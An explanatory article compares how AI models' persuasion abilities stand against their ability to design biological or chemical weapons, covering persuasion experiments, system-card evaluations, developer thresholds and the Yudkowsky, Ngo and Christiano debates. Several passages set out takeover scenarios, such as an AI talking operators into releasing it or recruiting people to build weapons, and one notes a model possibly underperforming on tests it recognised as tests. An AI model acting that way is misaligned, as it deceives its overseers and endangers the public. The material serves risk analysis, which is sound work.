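# The capability gap between AI that persuades people and AI that designs weapons

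## What are the two abilities, and what would count as a gap between them?

Developers and outside evaluators test general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. Two of these are persuasion, which means changing what a person believes or does by communicating with them, and the design of biological or chemical weapons. Progress on the two has been uneven. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI models now change people's minds more than champion debaters do in text conversations. But two experts in pandemic science probed GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in November 2026, and judged it weak at imagining new biological threats. OpenAI published their verdict in the system card, the safety report released with the model,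 and Turner quotes it in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

The two results suggest a wide gap between persuading people and inventing weapons, but how wide it looks depends on which tasks one compares. Persuasion ranges from changing a stranger's mind about a local tax to swinging a national election, and weapons work ranges from textbook knowledge to an actual attack. Comparing an easy task in one area with a hard task in the other will show a gap no matter how capable AI is.

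### Levels of persuasion

The lowest level is matching laypeople. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' account of previous research, early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than human communicators and could not match professional debaters. Later chatbots approached or passed the persuasiveness of crowd workers, whom researchers pay to do short tasks online.

Beating experts is a harder test, provided the experts are trying hard. The debaters in the 2026 experiments chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash, and they still lost. Researchers score such a contest by asking people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They then compare the results with those of a control group who chatted about something neutral.

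Changing people's behaviour is harder than changing their ratings, because they give up nothing by changing a rating. Success with opinions does not guarantee success with behaviour, since in some earlier work a model's effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and talking with an AI model raised donations by more than three times as much as talking with a professional canvasser. The stake was small, and about four and a half months later the researchers could detect no effect of either conversation on a new decision to donate.

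None of these experiments tested persuasion at the scale of a whole population. At that scale, the strength of one conversation matters less than how many people have it and how long the effect lasts. Suppose one campaign shifts 1,000 people by 12 points each and another shifts a million people by 1 point each. The weaker message produces more than eighty times as much total change. That total shrinks as the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the average effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

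OpenAI once defined its top level of persuasion by how strongly a model could persuade each person instead. Its first safety framework, from 2023, reserved that level for a model able to convince almost anyone to take action, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The 2026 results fall well short of that. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI model, and supporting a policy in a survey is much easier than taking action.

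### Stages of weapons work

Weapons work divides roughly into seven stages, four that happen in the head or on a computer and three in the physical world. Which stages a team must go through depends on whether it copies a known threat (an existing, documented weapon or agent) or creates a novel threat (one that nobody has made before).

| Stage | What it involves | Kind of work | Does copying a known threat require it? |
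|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Recalling and applying existing science | Intellectual | Yes |
| Planning | Putting people, supplies and steps in a workable order | Intellectual | Yes |
| Conceiving | Having the idea for something new | Intellectual | No |
| Designing | Turning the idea into an exact specification | Intellectual | Mostly not |
| Making | Producing it in a laboratory | Physical | Yes |
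| Testing | Finding out whether it behaves as intended | Physical | Yes, though earlier results exist to compare with |
| Using | Carrying out an attack | Physical | Yes |

A single model can be strong at one stage and weak at the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model answered about 61% of questions correctly on a test of practical virology, against 21.6% for the expert baseline. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, had access to versions with some safeguards off and left refused questions out of the score, so the figure reflects the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from it. The pandemic experts found the same model weak at conceiving, which requires new ideas rather than answers that somebody already knows.

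Design lies somewhere in between. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, without calling on a specialised biology model to produce the design. In laboratory tests, proteins based on those designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. Specialised models still helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, and predicting a protein's complete structure remained a weakness. A protein that binds to its target is also a much more modest achievement than a working weapon. But the result is evidence against treating all design as out of reach for general models. It also shows where design stops, because the company needed a laboratory to learn whether the proteins worked.

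A model has no hands, so it can only advise people or operate machines when a weapon is made, tested or used. Much of the skill of laboratory work is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing rather than from written instructions. Still, the line between intellectual and physical work is blurred. For the GPT-6.2 system card, the company Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory workflow Astra could carry out on its own in simulation, using harmless stand-in organisms. The task would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory, and the model had to design the experiment, run the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. Doing well in the simulation is evidence of good decisions about making and testing, but much weaker evidence that the same experiment would have worked at a real bench. In the passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI has not yet settled what result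 would be a cause for concern.

### Uplift

Because people do the physical work, evaluators often measure a model's uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. Suppose 20% of a control group complete a laboratory task with books and a search engine, and 30% of a second group complete it when they also have an AI model. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. If the figures were 2% and 3%, the factor would still be 1.5, but the difference would be only one percentage point. Among 1,000 people who try, that is 10 extra successes instead of 100. A headline that reports only the factor omits the percentage-point difference, which matters most for counting how many more people could succeed.

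The control group's resources matter as much as the arithmetic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling severe risks, measures a model's help against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A control group using the search engines of 2026, many of which write AI answers, would probably do better, which would make the same model look less helpful.

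Points of uplift and points of persuasion aren't comparable. In the invented experiment, ten points of uplift mean that ten more people in every hundred succeed. Ten points of persuasion mean that average agreement rises by ten on a 100-point scale, which could happen because a few people change their minds completely or because everyone shifts slightly. The model's role also differs, because it replaces the human expert in a persuasion contest, whereas in an uplift study it helps a person who may know very little. A model could perform worse than every expert in a field and still give a beginner dangerous help.

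### Thresholds, and why "known" and "novel" are far apart

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards under a developer's policy or a law. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes this arrangement as an "if-then" commitment.

OpenAI has two such levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company defines novices as people with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches Critical if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or, once connected to equipment, complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, and it commits to halting further development until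 it has specified what they must be. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that the company places GPT-6.2 Astra at High in this area.

High and Critical differ in the kind of help a model gives, not only in the amount, because they concern people with different needs. A novice who wants to copy a known threat lacks knowledge and practice, but the answers already exist somewhere. An expert already has that knowledge and practice, and needs an idea or a design that nobody in the field has found. A model that recalls and explains the literature very well could help the novice a lot and the expert hardly at all. OpenAI also expects different harms: more frequent attacks with familiar weapons at High, and at Critical a new agent that could kill millions of people while society has few defences ready. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said in June 2025 that it worried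 more about people replicating what experts already know well than about wholly new threats, which he did not think AI could yet produce (Axios, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

Anthropic also separates novel weapons from known ones. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its record of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

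Policies state their thresholds in words, so someone has to decide which experimental results meet them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the website ailabwatch, objects that the High level leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The invented uplift of 10 points could therefore be above or below the threshold.

### Three meanings of "gap"

A gap between persuasion and weapons design may refer to which ability arrives first, how far apart the two are on a scale of general capability, or what one requires that the other does not.

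It is easier to establish which ability comes first than exactly when each arrives. Models have already surpassed expert persuaders in text, while OpenAI, as thezvi quotes it, is only beginning to prepare for a model that crosses its Critical threshold in biology. Exact dates are harder because a model may have had an ability before an experiment demonstrated it. Hackenburg and colleagues did their follow-up in September 2026, up to ten months after the conversations, so models were taking part in these contests by late 2025. A negative result doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because testers may fail to draw it out. thezvi suspects that Astra did worse on the biology tests than it could have because it detected that they were tests.

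Measuring the distance between the two abilities requires a common scale and the score at which each one appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models began to out-persuade experts at a score of 140 on some index of general capability, and that the best model today scores 165 and still cannot conceive a novel threat. The distance is then at least 25 points, but nobody can put an upper limit on it until a model succeeds. The order in which the abilities appear is not enough to determine the distance, because one could follow the other within a month or after twenty years.

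There might be a gap because the two abilities require different things. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage in text-based persuasion largely to how much information it can deliver in a conversation, which a chatbot has plenty of. A novel weapon requires an original idea, then materials, a laboratory and repeated experiments. If the missing requirement is one that better models supply, such as originality, a scale of general capability may help predict when the gap will close. If it is laboratory work, scores on that scale could keep rising for years with little effect on the gap.

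### Two measures of general capability

General capability is how well a model does across many unrelated tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI summarises it in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. Epoch can use these scores to compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

A single score does not show which abilities a model is strong or weak in. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra scores about the same on the ECI as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but that does not show whether the two are equally good at biology or at argument. On the version of the index that OpenAI calculates for its own models, Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol score nearly the same, although several other tests found substantial differences between them. Despite their similar index scores, only Astra reached OpenAI's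 High safety threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

The time horizon measures a model's general capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. This does not mean it can be trusted to work unattended for four hours.

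Most of METR's tasks involve software, where a computer can check the outcome, so the time horizon doesn't measure persuasion or laboratory work. Length is also a poor guide to difficulty in either setting. The conversations in which models beat the debaters and laypeople lasted a median of 14 minutes, which would make persuasion a short task, even though the debaters had trained for years and still did worse than the models. In biology, much of the time is spent waiting for things to grow, and a month in the laboratory may include only a few hours of hard thinking.

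## Why might an AI learn to persuade before it learns to invent weapons?

People disagreed about whether AI would learn to persuade or to invent weapons first long before anyone could measure either ability. Much of the disagreement is about whether intelligence is a collection of separate skills or one skill with many uses. An AI could be a superb persuader for decades without inventing anything if the skills are separate, but if there is only one, an AI that persuades brilliantly should soon be able to do original science too.

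### Separate skills

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six tasks at which an AI might far outdo people, and called excellence at any one of them a "superpower". The tasks are improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and doing economically productive work. An AI that excelled at manipulating people could recruit supporters, or talk its operators into letting it out of a secure computer. An AI that excelled at researching technology could design advanced machines and weapons.

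Bostrom expected a full superintelligence to have all six abilities. He did not claim that they would arrive one at a time, and he left open whether a machine could have a few for long without gaining the rest. He could also imagine a specialised engineering AI that was superb at technology and useless at everything else. Such a machine would invent weapons long before it could persuade people, the reverse of what has happened so far.

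In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Altman added that this might have some very strange results, which Lee (2023) reported as a warning in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

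The post doesn't mention weapons. It implies a gap between persuasion and weapons design only if inventing a weapon takes something close to superhuman general intelligence, but a narrower ability might be enough. "Superhuman" persuasion is also vague. AI has already achieved it if the standard is beating champion debaters in text, but nobody has tested AI against the most persuasive person alive, leading a movement of millions. The other half of the prediction is also hard to check, because researchers have no agreed test of superhuman general intelligence.

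Altman gave no reason for the order in his post, but a later interview suggests a possible one. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025), he explained why accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover. If a model can change people's minds by accident, persuasion could be a by-product of making a chatbot that people like talking to. A new weapon is much less likely to come about by accident, because developing one takes many deliberate steps.

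### One skill with many uses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the abilities have far more in common than they appear to. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay he first posted in 2022, he argues that a fairly simple core structure explains why general intelligence exists, rather than just a set of unrelated special-purpose tricks. His main evidence is the human species, which walked on the Moon using brains that had evolved for other purposes.

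Eliezer Yudkowsky uses driving as an analogy for how abilities carry over between tasks. He argues that nobody could build a system that was very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because both tasks use the same methods. In written conversations in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, he gave a similar example from anatomy. The brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars, so people must design cars with abilities that evolved for something else. He thought the reasoning people use to prove theorems could also extend to chipping stone tools and manipulating other people.

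A scientist forms hypotheses about the world and then plans experiments to tell them apart, which means searching through possible actions for one that produces a useful result. An AI could do the same kind of search when talking to a person, looking for words that lead to a particular decision. An AI that is good enough at science would therefore already have much of what it needs for manipulation. Likewise, an AI that persuades by planning and by modelling its listener would already have much of what it needs for science. This second inference is much weaker if the AI persuades by reciting a lot of relevant facts.

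Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. He thought an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems by memorising many shallow patterns and searching very widely, without developing the deeper skill. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof without any information about the physical world. He also distinguished having an ability from using it. He thought humanity was unlikely to survive, but hoped that if it did, it would be by running a powerful AI to engineer tiny machines while keeping it away from modelling human psychology, which he considered more dangerous. That AI might never manipulate anyone, but he thought it could easily develop the ability.

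Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists several abilities that could each make an AI deadly, including building molecular machinery and treating humans as "manipulable machinery", but it doesn't predict whether persuasion or invention comes first. Yudkowsky considers the human mind an easy target because people understand it so poorly. He compares a person facing a superintelligent persuader to someone from the thirteenth century who sees the full design of an air conditioner and still doesn't understand why cold air comes out.

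A gap between these abilities in today's models is weak evidence against this view. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. He could say the same of a model that out-argues debaters but has no original ideas in biology, and conclude that the core skill hasn't arrived yet. That defence makes the view hard to test. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano complains that nobody can assess Yudkowsky's record because his predictions apply only at some later stage.

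### Gradual progress

Ngo thought an AI's abilities would depend heavily on what its developers trained it to do. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and for dealing with other people, but did very little to prepare them for science. He concluded that it should be easier to build an AI with Einstein's ability in science than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but replied that people would overestimate how far they could improve an AI's scientific ability without it gaining the other abilities too.

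Part of Ngo's evidence was that chess, Go and protein structure prediction all required much less general systems than people had expected. He thought AI would likewise surpass people at programming and many kinds of scientific research while still falling well short of general intelligence. An AI could also lack an ordinary skill because its training never rewarded that skill. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days, which might interpret the data brilliantly but forget what it was doing if left running for a month.

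He also read the human evidence differently, noting that people have bigger brains than chimpanzees but also have small adaptations for learning from one another and grow up surrounded by the knowledge of earlier generations. If culture explains most of the difference, the Moon landing is weaker evidence for a single core skill, because people could reach the Moon only after thousands of years of accumulated learning.

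Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what two skills have in common will imagine that the skills are more separate than they are. Ngo answered that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen, saying that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any creature able to see could also hear. Since both mistakes are possible, the disagreement is hard to settle by argument. Researchers can test it better with trained models, by checking whether improving one ability also improves another that nobody trained.

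Christiano saw several reasons to expect AI to surpass humans at research and development before it surpassed them at persuasion. If AI systems had the same balance of abilities as people, he wrote, they would pass both points at around the same time, and either could come first. But he expected developers to train AI mainly for research and give it tools designed for that purpose. He also expected many AI systems to work on a research project together, whereas a manipulator would often be a single system trying to win a debate. He added, very tentatively, that AI might be better suited to research anyway, because people evolved to deal with one another and are therefore harder to beat at it.

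Christiano's predicted order conflicts with Altman's, and the contests against debaters fit Altman's better. They don't refute Christiano, because he was predicting progress in research and development as a whole, and weapons design is an unusual part of it. A developer that wants its models to cure diseases has good reasons to train them in biology but also to avoid training them to invent pathogens. Its models could therefore be excellent at research and poor at weapons design, partly because the developer chose not to train them for it.

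Christiano also expected abilities to improve in small steps. Companies constantly train AI to do impressive things, so a system that could build nanotechnology would follow others that had done something slightly less impressive. He thought that before any AI could overpower humanity with such technology, other AI systems would have either killed people in "more boring ways" or transformed human research. On that view, the years between the first AI that is expert at persuasion and the first that can invent weapons might be dangerous, because an AI that couldn't design a new pathogen might still help someone reproduce an existing one.

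### Doubts about both abilities

An online post replying to Yudkowsky and two other writers about AI takeover argued that neither ability would come easily. It questioned how an AI could persuade large numbers of people to follow it. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through personal presence, oratory and a record of success, none of which comes naturally to a machine communicating by text or video. An AI could hide behind a human spokesman, but it would then depend on him. It could offer bribes, but governments can freeze bank accounts.

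The post expressed equal doubt about weapons. New technology requires precision manufacturing, raw materials, repeated tests and skills that people learn by doing, and extra intelligence does little to shorten the wait for any of these. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. The post also noted that the number of academic articles published annually had risen more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious acceleration in science. If adding so many researchers made so little difference, adding AI researchers might not help much either.

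Some of these doubts have held up better than others. One doubt in the post was how an AI would learn to manipulate people, since humans need years of practice and the usual trial-and-error training seemed a poor fit. Models have since beaten expert persuaders in conversation, although no experiment tested whether they could lead a movement. The argument about academic articles also has a problem, because if discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, steady progress may depend on ever more researchers, and their number would then matter a great deal. A fighter aircraft is also an unusually slow project, with thousands of parts and a production line to build. One reader of the post offered AlphaFold 2, the AI system that predicts protein structures, as evidence that more computing effort can speed up science.

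### Four explanations for the gap

The amount of text people have written can't explain why a language model would be good at argument but bad at biology and chemistry, because there is an enormous amount of text on all three. Models learn argument from speeches, reviews, court judgments and forum quarrels, and the text often includes the reply, so it records how another person reacted. They have also learned from writing on biology and chemistry, which is presumably why Astra did so well on the virology test.

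An AI might learn to persuade before it learns to invent weapons because persuasion rarely requires an original idea. A model can reuse an argument it has read, such as a century-old argument about a local tax, and still change the mind of someone who has not heard it. The scientific literature cannot include a weapon that nobody has thought of, so a model would have to go beyond what it has read to invent one.

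The speed of feedback probably matters more. The median conversation in the debate experiments took 14 minutes, so a persuader working without a break could fit about 37,500 into a year. If a round of laboratory work takes a month, a scientist who needs each result before planning the next experiment gets only 12 attempts a year. The scientist can test many samples at once but still has to wait a month for the results.

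Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that slow feedback is an obstacle but disagree about how AI will overcome it. Yudkowsky notes that making a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be impractical. To succeed, an AI would have to apply what it had learned on very different problems, so he again points to the single core skill. Christiano expects developers to train AI on smaller tasks with quick results and then combine those abilities in large projects, at first with many people involved. If he is right, AI should invent things sooner in areas where a big problem can be split into small parts that someone can check.

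He also argues that checking a result is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research. This is plainly true of computer programs, which either pass their tests or fail, and such quick checks have helped AI get better at hacking. In biology, checking may require a long experiment, so a scientist who can read a proposed design in an hour may still need months to find out whether it works.

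Feedback on persuasion is quick only when the aim is to change an opinion on the spot. Checking whether a belief has lasted takes months, and a campaign strategist may have to wait years for the next election. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay about which abilities would make AI agents dangerous, argues that an AI that improved itself very quickly would learn about people almost entirely without live interaction, because people are too slow. The essay calls it implausible that this would keep an AI from becoming superhuman at strategy. Still, slow feedback could hold back the more ambitious forms of persuasion, as it does biology.

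Tacit knowledge is another possible cause. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers at American laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They found that the work relied on judgement, which newcomers acquired over years of working alongside experienced colleagues. They argued that if everyone stopped designing and nobody trained successors, that judgement could disappear even though the documents survived, and future designers would have to reinvent part of the work.

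The history of other countries' nuclear programmes fits the argument that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge. Both the Soviet Union and Britain took longer than the United States to go from a full-scale programme to a first test, even though the Soviet Union had detailed information from spies and Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb. Tacit knowledge wasn't the only reason, since both countries also had to build an industry to produce the fissile material.

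Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case for biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), using historical records and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and can behave unpredictably, so working with them depends even more on specialised experience. Much of that experience belongs to teams and doesn't transfer easily between laboratories. She concluded that the lack of such knowledge was the greatest barrier to making biological weapons, ahead of materials and money. Because people have to share what they learn, good management matters as much as individual talent.

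Persuasion also involves tacit knowledge. A good salesperson often can't explain how they know when to stop talking. Yet models seem to have learned much of this skill from text, probably because written conversations show persuasion as it happens, including each remark and the reply. A laboratory manual describes the work but leaves out what the experimenter saw and felt, often because the writer never noticed that it mattered. Video and records from automated laboratories could capture more of this, so the barrier may weaken as developers collect better data.

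The last and most obvious explanation is that weapons require materials and equipment. A better model might reduce the number of failed experiments, but the work would still require a laboratory, and other people control who may buy the materials and equipment.

A good design might never become a weapon, because building one takes materials and tacit knowledge. These requirements explain less well why pandemic experts found Astra weak at imagining new biological threats, since imagining a threat takes no equipment. Scientists get some of their ideas from practical experience, so the lack of it may explain part of the weakness. But slow feedback and the absence of novel weapons from the literature explain it more directly, because they affect what a model can learn. Even a model that overcame both problems would still need someone with the practical skill to build the weapon.

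### Could persuasion replace design?

An AI that is better at persuasion than at weapons design could try to persuade people to design weapons for it. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* makes the general argument with the example of a Rubik's Cube. It doesn't matter whether an AI can turn the cube itself, because it can "pay or persuade" a human to solve it. The essay therefore recommends watching for AI agents that surpass the best groups of humans at real-world strategy, which includes predicting what people will do, building coalitions, delegating work and carrying out plans that last for years.

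*AGI Ruin* uses the same idea in a smaller role. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligent AI has already designed molecular machinery and needs a person only for a simple laboratory step, so it bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved.

Using persuasion to replace the design work itself would be much harder. For a known threat, somebody may already have the knowledge, so an AI could in principle try to find and persuade that person. For a novel threat, no expert has the answer yet, so the AI would have to recruit people capable of finding it and support them through years of research that might fail. It would also have to judge their progress, which is difficult for an AI that doesn't understand the science well.

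Resources are another limit. A reader of the essay objected that an agent on a laptop with little money wouldn't achieve much, however good its strategy. The author agreed that an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the means to act. A persuasive AI might get some of those means by raising money. But each person it recruits might go to the police. Suppose each recruit has a 2% chance of reporting the plan, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is about 67% with 20 recruits and about 13% with 100.

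Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best-known example of a group that tried to use its followers and money to develop weapons. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, some with university training in science, as well as large sums of money and its own laboratories. Some members were willing to commit murder for their leader, so he had more power over them than any AI model has had over the participants in a persuasion experiment. Yet the cult's repeated attempts to use biological agents caused no known deaths. Its two attacks with a chemical weapon, in 1994 and 1995, killed around 20 people, far fewer than its leaders had hoped.

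The cult was trying only to copy known weapons, and it still failed to make biological ones. This suggests that loyal followers are a poor substitute for people with the right experience. Ouagrham-Gormley offers secrecy as a reason. Scientists learn from one another by sharing problems and results, but a secret group has to keep its members apart and its activities hidden, which makes it harder to build the knowledge it lacks.

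An AI might avoid some of Aum's mistakes. The cult chose its scientists from among its believers, while an AI could approach specialists anywhere and might give them better technical advice than the cult had. Aum is also only one case. The American and Soviet governments both built biological weapons in the twentieth century, using large organisations and a great deal of money. An AI that could persuade a government to restart such a programme could make up for its own inability to design weapons, but that would be far harder than persuading strangers about public policy.

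Persuasion is therefore a more plausible substitute when the goal is to copy a known threat than when it is to create a new one. Even for known threats, Aum's record suggests that recruiting people is only a first step.

### What each view predicts

| View | Which ability comes first? | What happens to the gap? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Persuasion | It lasts until AI is much more generally capable | AI surpasses people across the sciences while the best human persuaders still win |
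| Yudkowsky | He names no order | It closes quickly once models have the core skill | AI does outstanding original science for years but remains poor at influencing people |
| Ngo | Whichever ability training rewards more | It can last if training stays uneven | Training for one ability reliably produces the others |
| Christiano | About the same time, with research slightly favoured | It closes in steps, with lesser inventions first | AI invents a weapon without having made any lesser inventions |
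| The sceptical post | Neither comes easily | Slow testing keeps weapons years away however clever the AI is | AI wins a mass following, or cuts weapons development from years to weeks |

The four explanations also lead to different expectations. If the main obstacle is that novel weapons are missing from the literature, models should be weak at original ideas in every science, including harmless ones. If the main obstacle is slow feedback, models should invent sooner in fields where a computer can check the results, and biology should catch up as simulations improve. If tacit knowledge matters most, AI should improve people's scores on written tests more than their success in the laboratory. If materials are the bottleneck, even a model with excellent ideas would lead to few additional finished weapons as long as suppliers controlled what people could buy.

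## How persuasive are AI systems, and how much general capability does that take?

Early experiments found AI and human persuaders roughly level. In 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, then its best model, could write arguments about as persuasive as people's with a good enough prompt. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested live debate by having 900 people argue with either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about its opponent, according to the review of earlier research in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026).

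People also cite the same result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion, which sounds more dramatic. Even odds are 1 to 1, so raising them by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, or a probability of 64.4%. GPT-4 won clearly but not overwhelmingly, and its opponents were ordinary internet users.

### Contests against experts

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for much stronger opponents. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They registered their plans before collecting data, so they could not pick the best-looking analysis afterwards. In the first three experiments, each persuader argued for one of ten British policy proposals, such as returning the Parthenon Marbles, keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Software assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the control group. Nobody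 told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

Each conversation lasted two to ten exchanges. The researchers compared participants' ratings with the control group's, which removes any change that comes from answering the same questions twice. They also adjusted for each participant's starting opinion, the issue, and how many of these conversations the participant had already had.

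The study tested six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. All had instructions to persuade people by giving them information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research. They moved people by 12.9 points on average, more than any group of humans did. In the table, the 95% interval is the range of leads reasonably compatible with the data.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points, with 95% interval) |
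|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, four days' notice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
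| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | As before, plus about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 crowd workers who had competed in four elimination rounds over three weeks. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which policies to argue for, and all the other persuaders had to argue for the same ones. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They still did slightly worse than the tournament winners, perhaps because canvassers aren't used to typing to strangers about public policy.

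The best persuader in each group except the random laypeople won £1,000, and the next three won smaller prizes. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. These incentives make lack of effort an unlikely explanation for the result.

Some humans might be much more persuasive than average, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates, which count the coached debaters twice, exceeded the AI average. The highest was a coached debater's 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI average. The method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, because a persuader with few conversations may have been lucky. Without that correction, three estimates were significantly above the AI average, but chance alone would produce about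 16 such results if every human were as persuasive as the AI.

The AI models led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Their lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy, partly because those people's views had more room to shift. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% came to support it after talking with an AI model, compared with between 24% and 34%, depending on the group, after talking with a human.

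### Why the AI models won

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply, and their replies averaged 54 words. The AI models answered in under a second, with an average of 294 words. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that these differences in speed and length explained the result, and tested this in a second experiment by trying to improve the humans and slowing down the AI.

To become more persuasive, 43 of the debaters trained with a coaching tool built for the study. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their own conversations, see how far each one had moved the participant, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, their messages were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

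Slowing down the AI worked much better. The researchers made the models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words, close to what the debaters had managed. The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed word limits only loosely, some of them writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, using the formula

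target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the conversations already completed. Suppose a model has averaged 57 words by the halfway point and the goal is 51. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5, or 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

With those limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The slowed AI kept people talking for almost as many turns as the unrestricted one, so shorter conversations do not explain the drop. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower both on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human.

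The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of humans and versions of AI, differences in the average number of claims could account for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 is associated with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40. When the researchers held the number of claims constant, the difference between AI and human persuaders was under 1.5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

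That R² comes from a small number of group averages, so it does not mean that counting claims would predict the outcome of a single conversation. The experiment also restricted speed and length together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

The debaters' figures suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. They made 54% more claims per conversation after coaching, a rise of 1.6, which implies an increase from about three to fewer than five. Yet they tied with an AI that made about 12. Something else must have made up the difference, perhaps a better choice of claims or a better sense of what the other person cared about. The AI had the advantage when it could write as much as it liked, but there is little sign that it was better at choosing what to say.

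### Do the claims have to be true?

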